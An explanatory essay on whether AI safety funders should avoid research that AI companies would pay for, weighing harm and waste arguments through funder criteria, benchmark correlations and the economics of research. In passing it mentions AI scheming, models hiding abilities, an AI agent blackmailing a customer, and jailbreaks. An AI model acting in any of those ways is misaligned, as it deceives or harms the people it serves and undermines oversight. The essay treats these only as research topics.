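# Should AI safety funders avoid research that companies would pay for?

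## What is the rule, and what two reasons stand behind it?

AI safety research is technical work that aims to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, whether because people misuse them or because the systems pursue goals nobody intended. The companies that build the most advanced systems do a good deal of this research. Government agencies and philanthropic foundations fund much of the rest, mostly at universities and nonprofit institutes. Their budgets are small compared with the companies' budgets, so they have to choose what to fund, and some follow a simple rule of not funding research that AI companies would pay for themselves.

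Two different worries support the rule. One is that research a company wants will make AI systems more powerful, so funding it does harm. The other is that the company will do the research anyway, so the grant wastes money. People often treat the two as one, and a funder who does so can reject a good project for a reason that doesn't apply to it.

A 2023 grant programme gives an idea of how the rule works in practice. The US National Science Foundation, a federal agency that funds basic research, opened the $20 million programme to fund work on the safety of machine-learning systems in high-stakes settings such as medicine. Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker since renamed Coefficient Giving, recommended a $5 million grant to the programme, which the agency would pass on to researchers. The call for proposals, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), ruled out projects that would raise safety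 mainly by improving ordinary measures of performance, such as accuracy on standard tasks. A team could apply for funding to make a tumour detector flag scans unlike any in its training data, but not to make it safer by improving its accuracy across the board.

Any maker of tumour detectors already pays for greater accuracy, so the exclusion removes much of what the rule would remove. The agency probably did not have the rule in mind, since it gave no reason that concerns companies or the pace of AI progress. It wrote in its opening lines that safety requires more than accuracy, efficiency and scalability, which suggests it simply thought general improvement was not a very good way to get safety.

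### The terms

*Commercial demand* is how much of their own money AI companies would spend on a piece of research for any business reason, not only to make a cleverer model. In *ceselder's Shortform*, a discussion thread on the forum LessWrong, one participant points out that no company wants a product that leaks users' personal information or writes code with faked test results, so alignment research (getting AI systems to do what people intend) is already commercially useful. The person replying agrees only in part, and thinks a company is unlikely to earn more from research into the inner workings of neural networks or into preventing scheming, in which an AI hides its real aims from its developers. If that is right, demand varies a lot between safety topics, and the rule mostly moves money around within the field.

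Safety research has a *capability externality* when, as a side effect, it makes AI systems more generally capable or brings capable systems sooner. "Externality" comes from economics, where it means an effect on people who took no part in a deal.

*Counterfactual impact* is the difference between what happens with a grant and what would have happened without it. Suppose a university team uses a grant to develop a lie detector for language models and publishes it in March. Without the grant, a company would have published the same thing in September. The grant has not given the world a lie detector, which was coming anyway. It has given the world six extra months with one. Those six months are the *head start*:

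head start = (date of the result without the grant) − (date of the result with the grant)

A head start of zero means the grant made no difference to timing. If nobody else would ever have done the work, the head start has no limit. Timing is usually the largest part of counterfactual impact, but the grant may also matter because the company might otherwise have built a worse detector or kept a good one to itself.

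*Neglectedness* is how little effort a problem receives, or will receive, from everyone else. The Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that funds research on cooperation among AI systems and people, asks, "Is this work likely to be done anyway?" Its example is a field where several research groups are knowingly racing to solve the same problem. The problem may be important, but one more grant will hardly speed up the solution.

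Research can be neglected even when companies have a commercial reason to want it. For example, Coefficient Giving has published a list of gaps in AI safety work that it would like someone to fill, and the list includes software that would help companies detect and block the theft of their models' weights. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and so are the company's main asset, which gives the company every business reason to want such software.

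The worry about harm draws on an older strategy, *differential technological development*, which means speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed it under that name in 2002. Someone who follows the strategy can still support work that touches on a dangerous technology, as long as the work advances protection more than danger. The Cooperative AI Foundation applies the idea to its own subject and calls it differential progress. An AI that understands other agents well can be better at both cooperating with them and deceiving them, and an AI that can bind itself to a promise can also bind itself to a threat. So the foundation looks for research that advances the cooperative uses more than the hostile ones. On this view, a capability externality counts against a project, but a large enough gain in protection can outweigh it.

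### Two arguments from one premise

The rule is the conclusion of two separate arguments, which have only their opening premise in common.

The harm argument:

1. AI companies would pay for this research.
2. Companies pay for research that makes AI systems more capable, so this research will advance capabilities.
3. Advances in capabilities do damage, because they leave less time to make the systems safe.
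4. So a grant for this research does damage.

The waste argument:

1. AI companies would pay for this research.
2. Companies carry out the research that they would pay for, so they will do this research with or without a grant.
3. A grant for work that would happen with or without it changes nothing.
4. So a grant for this research changes nothing, and the funder should spend the money elsewhere.

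The two arguments differ in premise 2. In the harm argument, a company's willingness to pay is evidence about what the research results would do to an AI system, while in the waste argument it is evidence about what the company's staff will work on next year. Either inference can be sound when the other is not.

Any company that sells a customer-service chatbot will build a filter to stop it from reading out other customers' addresses, since leaks drive customers away and may lead to a lawsuit. The filter doesn't make the underlying model more capable, so a funder can use the waste argument for declining to pay for it but has almost no harm argument. The reverse is true of a mathematical theory of how neural networks learn that would let every developer train better models. All the companies would like to have the theory, and each might contribute something, but perhaps none would pay the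 full cost of a ten-year project whose results its rivals could read for free. A funder therefore has the harm argument for declining, but not the waste argument.

Neither reason applies to some projects. A company might put a little money towards an independent test of whether models conceal their abilities, because a good result would help its reputation. But the company might never build the test itself or learn anything from it that would improve a model. A funder who applied the rule literally would still reject the project, because the rule's only criterion is whether a company would pay.

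Which worry a funder has matters in practice. A funder who fears harm needs to find out what a result would do to AI systems, and could perhaps deal with the problem by asking the researchers to share the sensitive parts privately, though this would not prevent waste. A funder who fears waste needs to find out what the companies plan to do and when, and could deal with the problem by paying only for the part of a project that the companies would skip.

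The two arguments are also in tension. Step 4 of the harm argument doesn't follow from step 3, because research can advance capabilities without the *grant* doing so. The grant does damage only if it causes an advance that would otherwise have come later or never. If the waste argument holds in full, the company would have had the same result on the same day without the grant. The funder has then lost some money and done little damage (leaving aside what the company does with the money it saved), but the grant has produced no safety benefit either. So a funder cannot consistently turn down a project on the grounds both that it is certain to happen anyway and that paying for it would speed up AI.

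Most real cases fall somewhere in between. If a grant produces a result six months sooner, the result's safety benefit and its effect on capabilities both come sooner, and funders need to calculate the net effect.

A defender of the rule can try to resolve the tension by applying the two worries to separate cases. If companies will do the research anyway, the grant is wasted, and if they won't, the grant does harm by causing an advance in capabilities, so the funder should decline in both cases. This is a better argument than the usual mixture because it relies on each worry only where the other doesn't apply. But when companies won't do the work, the grant also produces the whole safety benefit, and the argument fails unless it can show that the harm is larger than that benefit, which it hasn't done.

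### What funders have written

No funder appears to have stated the full rule in print. Several have published part of it, nearly always the waste argument.

The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Research Grants 2025* (2025) states the rule most clearly. On how neglected a project has to be, the foundation says it tries to avoid work that would be "likely to happen (soon) regardless of our support". It would be unlikely to fund research that aims at commercially valuable results or patents, because such research can typically attract other funding. The word "soon" means that work companies would only reach in ten years can still qualify. The foundation concedes that it is often hard to evaluate whether work would happen anyway. It treats commercial value as a rough sign that other money is available, not as a sign that the research would speed up AI. It raises its concern about dual-use capabilities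 separately, under differential progress, and doesn't connect it to what companies would pay for.

In 2026 the Cooperative AI Foundation issued a joint call, *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, Google.org and the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. One of its criteria, "philanthropic fit", requires a clear failure of markets, coordination or incentives that makes commercial interests unlikely to solve the problem. This is a more demanding version of the waste argument, because applicants must identify why companies will fall short. Google DeepMind's role as a funder is consistent with this criterion, since a company can sensibly pay into a shared fund for work that it would never take on alone.

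The UK AI Security Institute's *Grants* page, which covers a Challenge Fund that opened in March 2025 with awards of up to £200,000, gives the counterfactual reason without singling out commercial funding. The institute asks for research that would not occur without its funding, so it does not matter whether the alternative funder is a company, a university or another foundation.

The main text of Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals*, a 2025 call for technical safety research with a budget of roughly $40 million, contains no general test for commercial demand or capability side effects. But in its companion guide to the call's 21 research areas, Open Philanthropy set conditions close to the waste argument for two of the areas.

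One area concerns small language models that do more of their reasoning in readable text, where people can inspect it. AI companies were already building models that reason at length in text, because such models perform better. Open Philanthropy asked for proposals that go further in this direction than commercial researchers already have an incentive to go, under the label "Beyond the commercial frontier". This policy is subtler than the rule, because the funder stays in an area that companies care about and funds the work there that they would not do.

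The other area concerns inputs that lead a model to break its developer's rules. Open Philanthropy wanted cases in which the model competently pursues a forbidden goal. It excluded hallucinations, misunderstandings and honest mistakes because it expected incompetent failures to disappear as developers made their models more generally capable. This extends the waste argument to problems that companies would solve without setting out to.

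The harm argument does not seem to have shaped the guide much. In a passage on techniques that use a model's internal workings, Open Philanthropy invited research on drawing out a model's full abilities during safety tests. It said, without adding a warning, that strong versions of such techniques could function as "post-training capability augmentation", meaning they could make a finished model more capable.

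One large fund, the £15 million Alignment Project, treats commercial interest as a point in a project's favour. It opened in July 2025 with Anthropic and Amazon Web Services among its backers. The AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* tells applicants to consider how their research aligns with the needs of industry or regulators. For-profit companies can apply, and the backers offer venture capital for commercial alignment solutions. The fund presumably values commercial interest because a safety technique protects nobody until a developer uses it. The fund also considers neglect, but by the AI safety community rather than by companies. *The Alignment Project by UK AISI*, which lists the fund's research areas, says that the institute deliberately chose areas that this community underrates.

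Published criteria don't fully show how committees make decisions, and individual grantmakers do discuss capability side effects in online forums. But arguments for the rule itself appear mainly in essays and comments. *The case for independent AI safety funding*, which supports a fund for researchers at nonprofits and universities, argues that AI companies have incentives to prefer safety solutions that improve their financial position. This provides a premise for the waste argument, since the natural inference is that outside money should go to other safety solutions.

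The forum post *When is AI safety research harmful* makes both arguments. Safety research gets AI systems to do what people want, which makes them more capable in practice and makes companies more likely to deploy them. If safety is very hard, a system that looks safe when it is deployed probably isn't. The post also argues that highly theoretical research plausibly wouldn't happen otherwise and so adds to the total, while empirical research has a smaller counterfactual impact. Its conclusion is tentative and depends on whether partial safety gives partial protection. The two arguments are in tension here too, because if a grant for empirical work has little counterfactual impact, it can't do much to hasten deployment either.

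A commenter on Open Philanthropy's guide reached a similar conclusion for a different reason. Another reader had urged more funding for methods such as debate, in which AI systems argue against each other to help a human judge assess their answers. The commenter, who expressed low confidence, replied that companies would adopt such methods anyway if they helped with capabilities, and would otherwise ignore them because the case that they reduce risk is weak. On this view the grant is wasted either way, and the argument does not depend on the research being harmful. The other reader answered that debate involves many fiddly design decisions and is expensive to refine, so companies might well not adopt it unaided. The commenter later added a note conceding that the original objection had been "at least somewhat wrong".

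## Does a company's willingness to pay show that research speeds up AI?

The harm argument treats a company's willingness to pay for safety research as a sign that the results will make AI systems more generally capable, meaning better at reasoning, planning and giving accurate answers across ordinary tasks. Companies do spend heavily on research that improves these abilities. But they also pay for lawyers and security guards, whose work doesn't make AI more capable. Whether the inference holds for safety research depends on why the company would pay for it.

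### Why companies pay for safety research

*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) describes three commercial incentives for safety research. A company may want a good *reputation*, which attracts customers and skilled staff and reduces the risk of a scandal. It may need to satisfy *regulation*. Or it may expect the research to improve the *usefulness* of its products. The paper lists these incentives to predict which safety topics companies would take up, not to test what speeds up AI. The list still helps with that question, because only usefulness is directly connected to capability.

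Companies have good reasons to want research on unlearning, for example, which removes chosen knowledge from a trained model. European data protection law gives people a right to have their personal data erased, and a company that can remove one person's data from a model doesn't have to retrain it from scratch. The company could also reassure a regulator by showing that it has removed knowledge relevant to biological weapons. Delaney and colleagues don't expect unlearning to make AI systems more useful, except by letting companies deploy less risky systems in more places. If anything, unlearning makes a model less capable, because it removes knowledge.

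Even when a company pays for research to make its product more useful, that is mixed evidence that the research speeds up AI. Robustness research is meant to make systems behave acceptably when they meet unusual or hostile inputs. Companies have strong reason to pay for it because it would let them sell AI for surgery or driving. Yet a robust system is sometimes more cautious, with slightly worse peak performance, and Delaney and colleagues think companies will often accept that tradeoff.

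Commercial incentives can also discourage research, for reasons that may or may not involve capability. A company may avoid building deliberately deceptive models for study because the results could prompt new regulation or help a court find the company negligent after an accident. A funder can't infer the research's effect on capabilities from this reluctance. The same company may avoid research on limiting how much power an AI agent seeks because a limited agent would be worse at managing a supply chain, so in this case low demand does reflect a loss of capability.

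Suppose, as an invented example, that a funder is considering 100 safety projects, 30 of which would noticeably advance general capabilities. Companies would pay for 24 of those 30 and for 35 of the other 70. If the funder learns only that a company would pay for a project, the probability that it advances capabilities rises from 30% to 41% (24 out of 59). Now suppose companies want 20 of the 59 purely for reputation or regulation, and none of those 20 advances capabilities. The probability for the remaining 39 is then 62%. In this example, the funder learns more from the reason for the demand than from the demand itself. Of the 41 projects that no company would pay for, 6 would still advance capabilities.

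### Three routes from safety work to faster AI

**Better models.** Research speeds up AI most directly when it produces a technique that makes models perform better across the board. RLHF is the usual example. A company can try such a technique on its own models and will pay for it if it works, so demand is a good guide to this effect once a technique is ready to use. It is a much weaker guide for early theoretical work. For example, research on *eliciting latent knowledge* tries to get at information that a model has learned but does not report, perhaps because it has also learned to tell people what they want to hear. Delaney and colleagues point out that using this information could improve performance, but they expect most companies to find the work unattractive because much of it is still very theoretical.

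A safety feature can speed up AI by bringing in more money, even if it doesn't change what a model can do. If a chatbot stops insulting people, more businesses will buy it, and the developer can spend the extra revenue on computing power or use it to attract investors. A company's willingness to pay is almost by definition evidence of this effect, since the company pays because it expects more revenue. But it probably overstates the effect, because some of the customers a company wins with a better safety record come from its rivals, and their business gives the industry as a whole no more to invest than before.

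Safety research can also speed up capabilities research. Mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings, could help engineers see why a model fails. Delaney and colleagues expect better interpretability to accelerate the science of deep learning, though nobody knows which improvements would follow. Safety tests may have a similar effect. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, has studied whether models can copy themselves and operate on their own, and anyone trying to build a better AI agent could use the same tests as a target. A company's willingness to pay is a poor measure of these effects, because the benefits are uncertain and spread across the whole field. A company may also be unwilling to pay for a test that it can use for free once someone else has published it.

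A funder who treats companies' willingness to pay for research as a sign that it speeds up AI will therefore make two kinds of mistake. One is rejecting harmless work. Suppose a law requires every developer to document how it tested a model, and companies would gladly pay someone to design good forms. The forms might help them sell a product sooner in a regulated market. Whether earlier release is dangerous is a separate question, but the companies would learn nothing from the forms about building a better model.

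The other mistake is to assume that research won't advance capabilities because no company wants it yet. A funder might support work on eliciting latent knowledge for this reason, even though success could make models perform much closer to the limit of what they know. For someone who fears acceleration, this is the more serious mistake, because no company would otherwise have made the advance.

### Measuring capability effects directly

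A funder could also ignore demand and look at what the research does to a model. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, recommended that safety researchers do this for every new method. They think capability externalities have a mixed effect on risk, because a more intelligent model may avoid some accidents but can also do more damage. They want researchers to improve the balance between safety and capabilities, which means measuring how much a method improves a safety score and whether it also raises scores on standard tests of general ability.

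Their example is anomaly detection, in which a model has to notice that an input is unlike its training data. They compared image classifiers by their accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test, and by their success at spotting anomalies. More accurate classifiers were generally better at spotting anomalies too. A researcher can therefore report progress on anomaly detection by building a more accurate classifier, but the model is no safer than expected for its accuracy. Other methods improve detection with little change in accuracy, so the model spots anomalies better than is typical for classifiers of similar accuracy.

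Researchers need methods of this kind to make much progress, because on a similar plot the trend reaches a detection score of only about 88% even for a classifier that never makes a mistake (guessing scores 50%). Commercial demand wouldn't help a funder tell the two approaches apart, because a company that makes medical scanners might pay for either.

Hendrycks and Mazeika drew a similar distinction in research on human preferences. Developers train models on people's choices between, say, two summaries or two pieces of code, and often describe this as teaching the model human values. But people prefer smarter models, so training on these *task preferences* can amount to making the model smarter. Hendrycks and Mazeika suggested modelling more lasting human values instead, such as pleasure, knowledge and friendship, along with the considerations that moral philosophers use to judge actions.

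They separated truthfulness in the same way, into accuracy, calibration (having the right degree of confidence) and honesty (saying what one believes). Greater accuracy advances capabilities, so they advised safety researchers to work on the other two. In a series of forum posts rating safety topics, Hendrycks and co-authors noted that even honesty research could advance capabilities, because lie detection could uncover hidden knowledge in models that developers might then use to improve them.

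### The "Safetywashing" correlations

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024), which Hendrycks and Mazeika co-authored, applied this thinking to the benchmarks, or standard tests, that safety researchers use. The title is the paper's term for passing off progress in capabilities as progress in safety.

To get a single measure of capability, the researchers first collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, including mathematics problems, medical exam questions and common-sense reasoning. A model that does well on one test tends to do well on the others. The researchers then used a statistical method called principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of the scores that varies most between models. This sum accounted for about 71% of the variation between models, and they used it as each model's capabilities score.

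For each safety benchmark, they then ranked the models by safety and by capability and calculated the correlation between the two rankings, reversing the benchmark's scale where necessary so that a higher score always meant safer. A correlation of 100% means that the rankings are identical, 0% that they are unrelated, and −100% that one is the reverse of the other. The capability tests correlated with one another at 67.5% on average, so a safety benchmark that correlates with capability that strongly is hardly distinct from a capability test. The researchers counted anything below 40% as low.

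| What a high score indicates | Benchmark | Correlation with capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding long texts (used in research on supervising advanced AI) | QuALITY | 88.8% |
| Recognising everyday moral norms | ETHICS | 82.2% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81.2% |
| Giving answers of the kind people prefer | MT-Bench | 78.7% |
| Treating groups alike in decisions such as loans | Discrim-Eval | 33.2% |
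| Resisting "jailbreak" prompts written by people | Human Jailbreaks | −31.4% |
| Avoiding harmful behaviour in text-based games | MACHIAVELLI | −49.9% |
| Not repeating the user's preferred answer | Sycophancy | −66.8% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP (biosecurity) | −87.5% |

Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks were closely tied to general capabilities. Companies have reasons to want good results at both ends of the table, from models that give answers people like, where the correlation with capabilities is 78.7%, to models that resist jailbreaks, where it is −31.4%. Knowing that a company wants a safety property would therefore not have helped anyone predict its correlation with capabilities.

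Knowing the research topic doesn't always show whether the work speeds up AI either. For example, two standard measures of language models' calibration, meaning how well their confidence matches how often they are right, correlated very differently with accuracy. The Brier score had a correlation of 95.5%, because it rewards accuracy as well as calibration. Root-mean-square calibration error, which doesn't reward accuracy, had a correlation of only 20.1%.

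The ETHICS result counts against the advice to model human values instead of task preferences. Scores on ETHICS, which tests whether a model recognises ordinary moral considerations, were slightly more correlated with capabilities than scores on MT-Bench, which tests how well a model satisfies task preferences. Ren and colleagues suggest that as models become more capable, they know more about ethics but don't behave more ethically.

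Later studies support this general picture but give reason to doubt individual figures. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) measured honesty separately from accuracy and found that larger models were more accurate but no more honest. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026), a review of 40 benchmarks, notes preliminary evidence from several of them that more capable models are easier to attack or misbehave more on their own.

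Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Model rankings on tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were more closely related to rankings on capability tests than to one another. In one question from a widely reported bias test, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model is asked which of them is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A prejudiced model might answer "John", but so might a model that reasons badly. Model rankings on this test resemble rankings on reasoning tests more than rankings on other bias tests. The broad findings held for models released before October 2024 and for later ones.

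Desai and colleagues also found that a test's format affects the rankings it produces more than its subject does. Tests in which one AI model grades another's written answers tend to produce similar rankings whatever they are about. Capability tests mostly use multiple-choice or exact answers, so a safety test with a different format may look distinct from capability partly because of its format.

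The choice of models can matter as much. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) examined a benchmark in which models judge whether recorded actions by AI agents were safe. Scores covering both safe and unsafe records had a 71% correlation with MMLU, a test of general knowledge, but scores covering only the safe records had a 16% correlation. For the safe records, the correlation had been 85% among the first nine models tested. The "Safetywashing" study used 26 models, which is better than nine but still not many.

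### Why a correlation does not measure acceleration

Even a perfectly reliable correlation would not show a funder how much a project speeds up AI. The "Safetywashing" figures show how safety scores change as developers build more capable models, but the harm argument depends on how capabilities change when researchers work on safety. Children with bigger feet read better because they are older, but reading lessons don't make their feet grow. A team might raise scores on the ETHICS benchmark with a method that improves nothing else, and a team working on jailbreaks might find a better way to train models in general. The −87.5% correlation for biological weapons means that more capable models know more biology, not that unlearning slows AI down.

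Ren and colleagues mostly take a high correlation between a safety property and model capabilities to mean that ordinary progress will probably improve that property anyway, so safety researchers should work on problems that will persist. This is a form of the waste argument. A funder who treats the same correlation as evidence of harm is misreading it, because it doesn't measure harm.

Testing the same model before and after applying a new method, in the spirit of Hendrycks and Mazeika's advice, avoids the confusion about cause and effect. But it captures only the speedup that comes from better models, not from extra revenue or cheaper research. It also doesn't give a result in units of time.

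Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, used a measure that comes closer. The *compute-equivalent gain* of a technique is the factor by which a developer would have to increase the computing power used in training to get the same improvement without the technique. If developers increase their training compute by a factor of *G* each year, a technique with a gain of *g* is worth roughly this much time:

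years gained = log *g* ÷ log *G*

Davidson and colleagues reviewed techniques that developers apply after training, such as teaching a model to use a web browser. They found that most of the techniques improved performance more than a fivefold increase in training compute would, and some more than a twentyfold increase would. If training compute grew fourfold a year, a fivefold increase would take about fourteen months. Applying the techniques typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training, so even a small grant could in principle have a large effect on capabilities.

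The fourteen months would still overestimate a grant's effect in most cases. Each technique helps with only some tasks, and only if developers adopt it. Someone else might also have found the technique soon afterwards.

### How much acceleration is acceptable?

Even a funder who could measure capability effects perfectly would have to decide how large an effect to tolerate. Paul Christiano, a researcher known for early work on RLHF, debated this with Dan Hendrycks in an online discussion soon after the release of ChatGPT. Christiano thought it would be a mistake to avoid all safety work that improves capabilities, and gave robustness and RLHF as examples of what would be lost. He thought that giving up realistic approaches to safety for small delays in the adoption of AI would be a very bad trade.

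Hendrycks replied that researchers have plenty of other work to choose from, since most research on adversarial robustness (resistance to inputs designed to fool a model), transparency, anomaly detection and honesty does not improve general capabilities. He agreed that the underlying aim is a better balance between safety and capabilities. But he thought it unwise for researchers to weigh that balance case by case, because they have strong incentives to make models more powerful and can easily persuade themselves that the safety benefit justifies it. He argued that a large research field needs a measurable standard, and proposed minimizing effects on general capabilities.

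Christiano objected that this standard can favour the worse of two projects. Suppose that, for the same amount of labour, one project produces 1 unit of safety and no capabilities, while another produces 10 units of safety and 1 unit of capabilities. He suggested valuing research by a formula like this, where *X* is the amount of safety progress that would make up for one unit of acceleration:

value = safety progress − *X* × acceleration

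The pure safety project is worth 1 and the mixed project is worth 10 − *X*, so the mixed project is better whenever *X* is less than 9. A funder who rejects any project that affects capabilities acts as though *X* were infinite.

Christiano also guessed at the size of the effect. If a tenth of AI researchers worked on safety and ignored side effects, he thought they would speed up overall progress by less than 1%. Adding 10% more capabilities researchers might speed it up by only about 3%, because each extra researcher adds less and progress depends heavily on computing power. Safety researchers would add less still, since they aren't trying to speed things up. At 1%, an advance that was ten years away would arrive about five weeks sooner. Christiano called this a rough argument from general considerations. Another participant objected that a few ideas from safety researchers, including RLHF,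 may have mattered far more than the average. Christiano answered that companies make progress mainly by spending money on larger models, and that clever ideas have mattered less than people think.

Christiano's formula seems to describe what a funder should care about. Hendrycks's worry about biased judgement is serious, but it applies more to a safety team inside an AI company than to a foundation, which earns nothing from a better model.

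Part of the disagreement was about what counts as a capability. Christiano pointed out that companies can't use AI in many products because it is unreliable or produces confident but false statements, so any safety research that fixes these problems in practice will make AI more valuable. Hendrycks answered that a more valuable product is not the same as a more generally capable model. He accepted that companies are more likely to deploy systems that seem safe, and that this could bring dangerous AI sooner, but he thought this effect was very small compared with the effect of working on capabilities directly. He also warned against counting every indirect effect, since even public discussion of AI risk may attract investment in AI.

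Neither Hendrycks nor Christiano would use commercial demand as the test. Hendrycks's standard allows funders to support robustness research that companies badly want, provided it doesn't improve general capabilities. Christiano's also allows research that does improve them, if the safety benefit is large enough. Hendrycks did think that other researchers' interests should affect what safety researchers do. He wrote that if adversarial robustness ever became the best way to raise accuracy, capabilities researchers would flood into the area, and safety researchers should then move on to something else.

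## Does it show that companies would have done the work anyway?

Hendrycks's advice to leave a topic once capabilities researchers start working on it in large numbers assumes that people with a commercial reason to do research will do it, and the waste argument assumes the same about companies. This is often true, and AI companies will make their chatbots answer faster without a grant. But economists have argued since the 1950s that companies leave a lot of research undone even when they would benefit from it. Companies that do the work may also finish it years later than grant-funded researchers would have.

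### Why companies leave useful research undone

Richard Nelson gave the classic explanation in *The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research* (1959). A company pays the whole cost of its basic research but gets only part of the benefit, because other companies can use the results too. It therefore does less research than would be best for society. Long delays and uncertain results make the shortfall worse. Nelson expected companies with many different products to do more basic research, since they are more likely to find a use for an unexpected result. By that reasoning, AI companies should do more than most, because one model can serve customers in almost every industry.

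Kenneth Arrow, in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962), pointed out that knowledge is also hard to sell. Buyers can't judge what information is worth until they see it, and by then they no longer need to pay for it. A small team with a new way to detect deception in language models would have this problem when trying to sell it to any developer. Even if the developer badly wanted the method, the team might earn too little from it to finish the work.

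Safety results spread easily between AI companies, which can copy a published training method for free and often hire each other's staff. Companies can also benefit from a rival's safety work without copying it. If one company's AI agent blackmails a customer, other customers may decide that AI agents in general are a bad idea, because such failures are too rare for a competitor to prove that its own agent is safer. Preventing the blackmail therefore protects rivals' sales too. But some safety improvements, such as fixing needless refusals, mostly benefit the company that makes them, because customers can easily see which chatbot refuses fewer harmless requests.

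Suppose five companies would each gain $4 million from a safety method that costs $10 million to develop. Together they would gain $20 million, but no single company would pay $10 million to gain $4 million. Unless they agree to share the cost, nobody will develop the method, even though there is commercial demand for it.

Companies may hold back even when each would profit from paying the whole bill. Suppose the method is worth $12.5 million to each of them and whoever develops it will publish it. Every company would rather pay than go without, but would most like a competitor to pay. The sociologist Andreas Diekmann analysed this situation in 1985 as the *volunteer's dilemma*. Let *n* be the number of companies, *c* the cost and *b* the benefit to each. A company has no reason to prefer either paying or waiting when the chance that all the others wait is exactly *c* ÷ *b*. If every company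 decides independently and waits with the same probability, it follows that:

chance that nobody does the work = (*c* ÷ *b*)^(*n* ÷ (*n* − 1))

The chance that every company waits is 76% with five companies and 64% with two, so a funder should be less confident that one of them will develop the method when more companies want it. If the method cost $1 million, the chance that all five would wait would fall to about 4%. Real companies can talk to each other and reconsider every year, so the usual result is probably delay rather than permanent deadlock. The model still suggests that a funder should compare a single company's gain with the cost, rather than count how many companies are interested.

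A company that keeps its results secret avoids helping its rivals. This gives it a stronger incentive to do the research, but only its own models become safer. A grant that leads to publication can therefore make a large difference even if a company already has the same result.

Distant payoffs are another obstacle. Eric Budish, Benjamin Roin and Heidi Williams studied them in *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?* (2015), using data on cancer drug trials. To get a drug approved, a company usually has to show that it helps patients live longer. This takes much longer for early cancer than for advanced cancer, because most patients with early cancer survive for years even without the new drug. Companies usually file patents before trials begin, so a longer trial leaves them less time to sell the drug without competition. Budish and colleagues found that companies ran far more trials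 for cancers that kill quickly.

Two comparisons suggest that the delay itself matters, though early cancers might also be harder to treat with drugs. Publicly funded trials were less concentrated on advanced cancers than privately funded ones were. Companies also invested more in blood cancers, where regulators accept early signs of success such as blood counts. The study estimated that Americans diagnosed with cancer in a single year lost about 890,000 years of life because of the bias against long trials.

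AI companies rely much less on patents, so only part of this finding carries over to them. But Budish and colleagues also considered impatience, which could affect any company. It could matter for methods of supervising AI systems far more capable than people, which nobody can fully test until such systems exist. Within research on human feedback, Delaney and colleagues similarly expected companies to work on improvements to RLHF, which they could use straight away, before more speculative methods such as debate.

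### How soon would someone else arrive?

When a company does intend to do the research, the value of a grant depends on how much sooner the grant gets it done. Studies of *simultaneous discovery*, in which several people independently discover the same thing, give some idea of how long this head start might be. In the early 1960s, the sociologist Robert Merton described a study he and Elinor Barber had done of 264 such cases. In 20%, the discoveries came within a year of each other, and in another 18%, within two years. In 34%, they were ten or more years apart.

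If there were a constant one-in-five chance each year that someone would repeat a discovery, 36% of the gaps would be shorter than two years, close to what Merton and Barber found. But only 11% would last ten years or more, about a third of the share they found. The cases seem to be a mixture of discoveries that several people were about to make and discoveries that were far ahead of their time, so a funder could learn little about a particular project from the average gap.

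The figures also leave out every discovery that only one person made. Merton thought many of these would have had a second discoverer, who gave up after seeing the first one's publication. He was probably right about some, but nobody can observe how long the second discoverer would have taken. Long gaps get into the record mainly when people overlook the first discovery, as botanists overlooked Gregor Mendel's work on heredity for more than thirty years. AI researchers post their papers online and read each other's within days. A company that would have needed five more years to reach a result will read about it instead, so modern records will contain mostly short gaps even if many grants produce long head starts.

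Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein partly solved this problem in *Scooped!* (2025) by studying biologists who work out the shapes of proteins. These biologists deposit their results in a shared database before making them public, so the records show when two teams were working on the same protein. Teams that lost such a race were only about 2.5% less likely to publish than the winners, although they received about 20% fewer citations. In these cases, a second team was close behind. But Hill and Stein could identify a race only if the losing team had already deposited its result, so their data can't show how often a winner had no competitor.

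Michaël Bikard's *Made in Academia* (2018) compared papers reporting the same discovery, one from a university and one from a company. Inventors were 23% less likely to cite the university's paper in their patents. If AI developers have the same habit, a safety method that a university finds six months before a company would have may come into use less than six months sooner.

AI safety researchers have also published similar work at nearly the same time. In September 2023 a team led by Hoagy Cunningham, working mostly outside the large companies, published a study of *sparse autoencoders*, tools that separate a model's internal activity into simpler parts that people can often understand. Anthropic published a more detailed study of the same idea about three weeks later. Lee Sharkey, a member of Cunningham's team, had already posted early results with other colleagues in December 2022, and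 Anthropic cited them. Anthropic might have taken longer if outside researchers had never worked on the idea, so grants for outside research could have gained more than three weeks.

Companies sometimes announce their plans, which gives a funder better evidence than any historical average. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company set a goal in February 2026 to develop an internal method for finding jailbreaks in its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons. The method had to be at least as good as the combined efforts of everyone in its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders to find weaknesses. Anthropic said that progress on this research problem might be hard to predict, and set a target date of January 2027. It met the goal in October 2026 with an automated system. If a funder had given an outside team a two-year grant to build the same thing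 when Anthropic set the goal, Anthropic would have finished within the grant's first year, though its system does not necessarily help other developers.

### What the companies published

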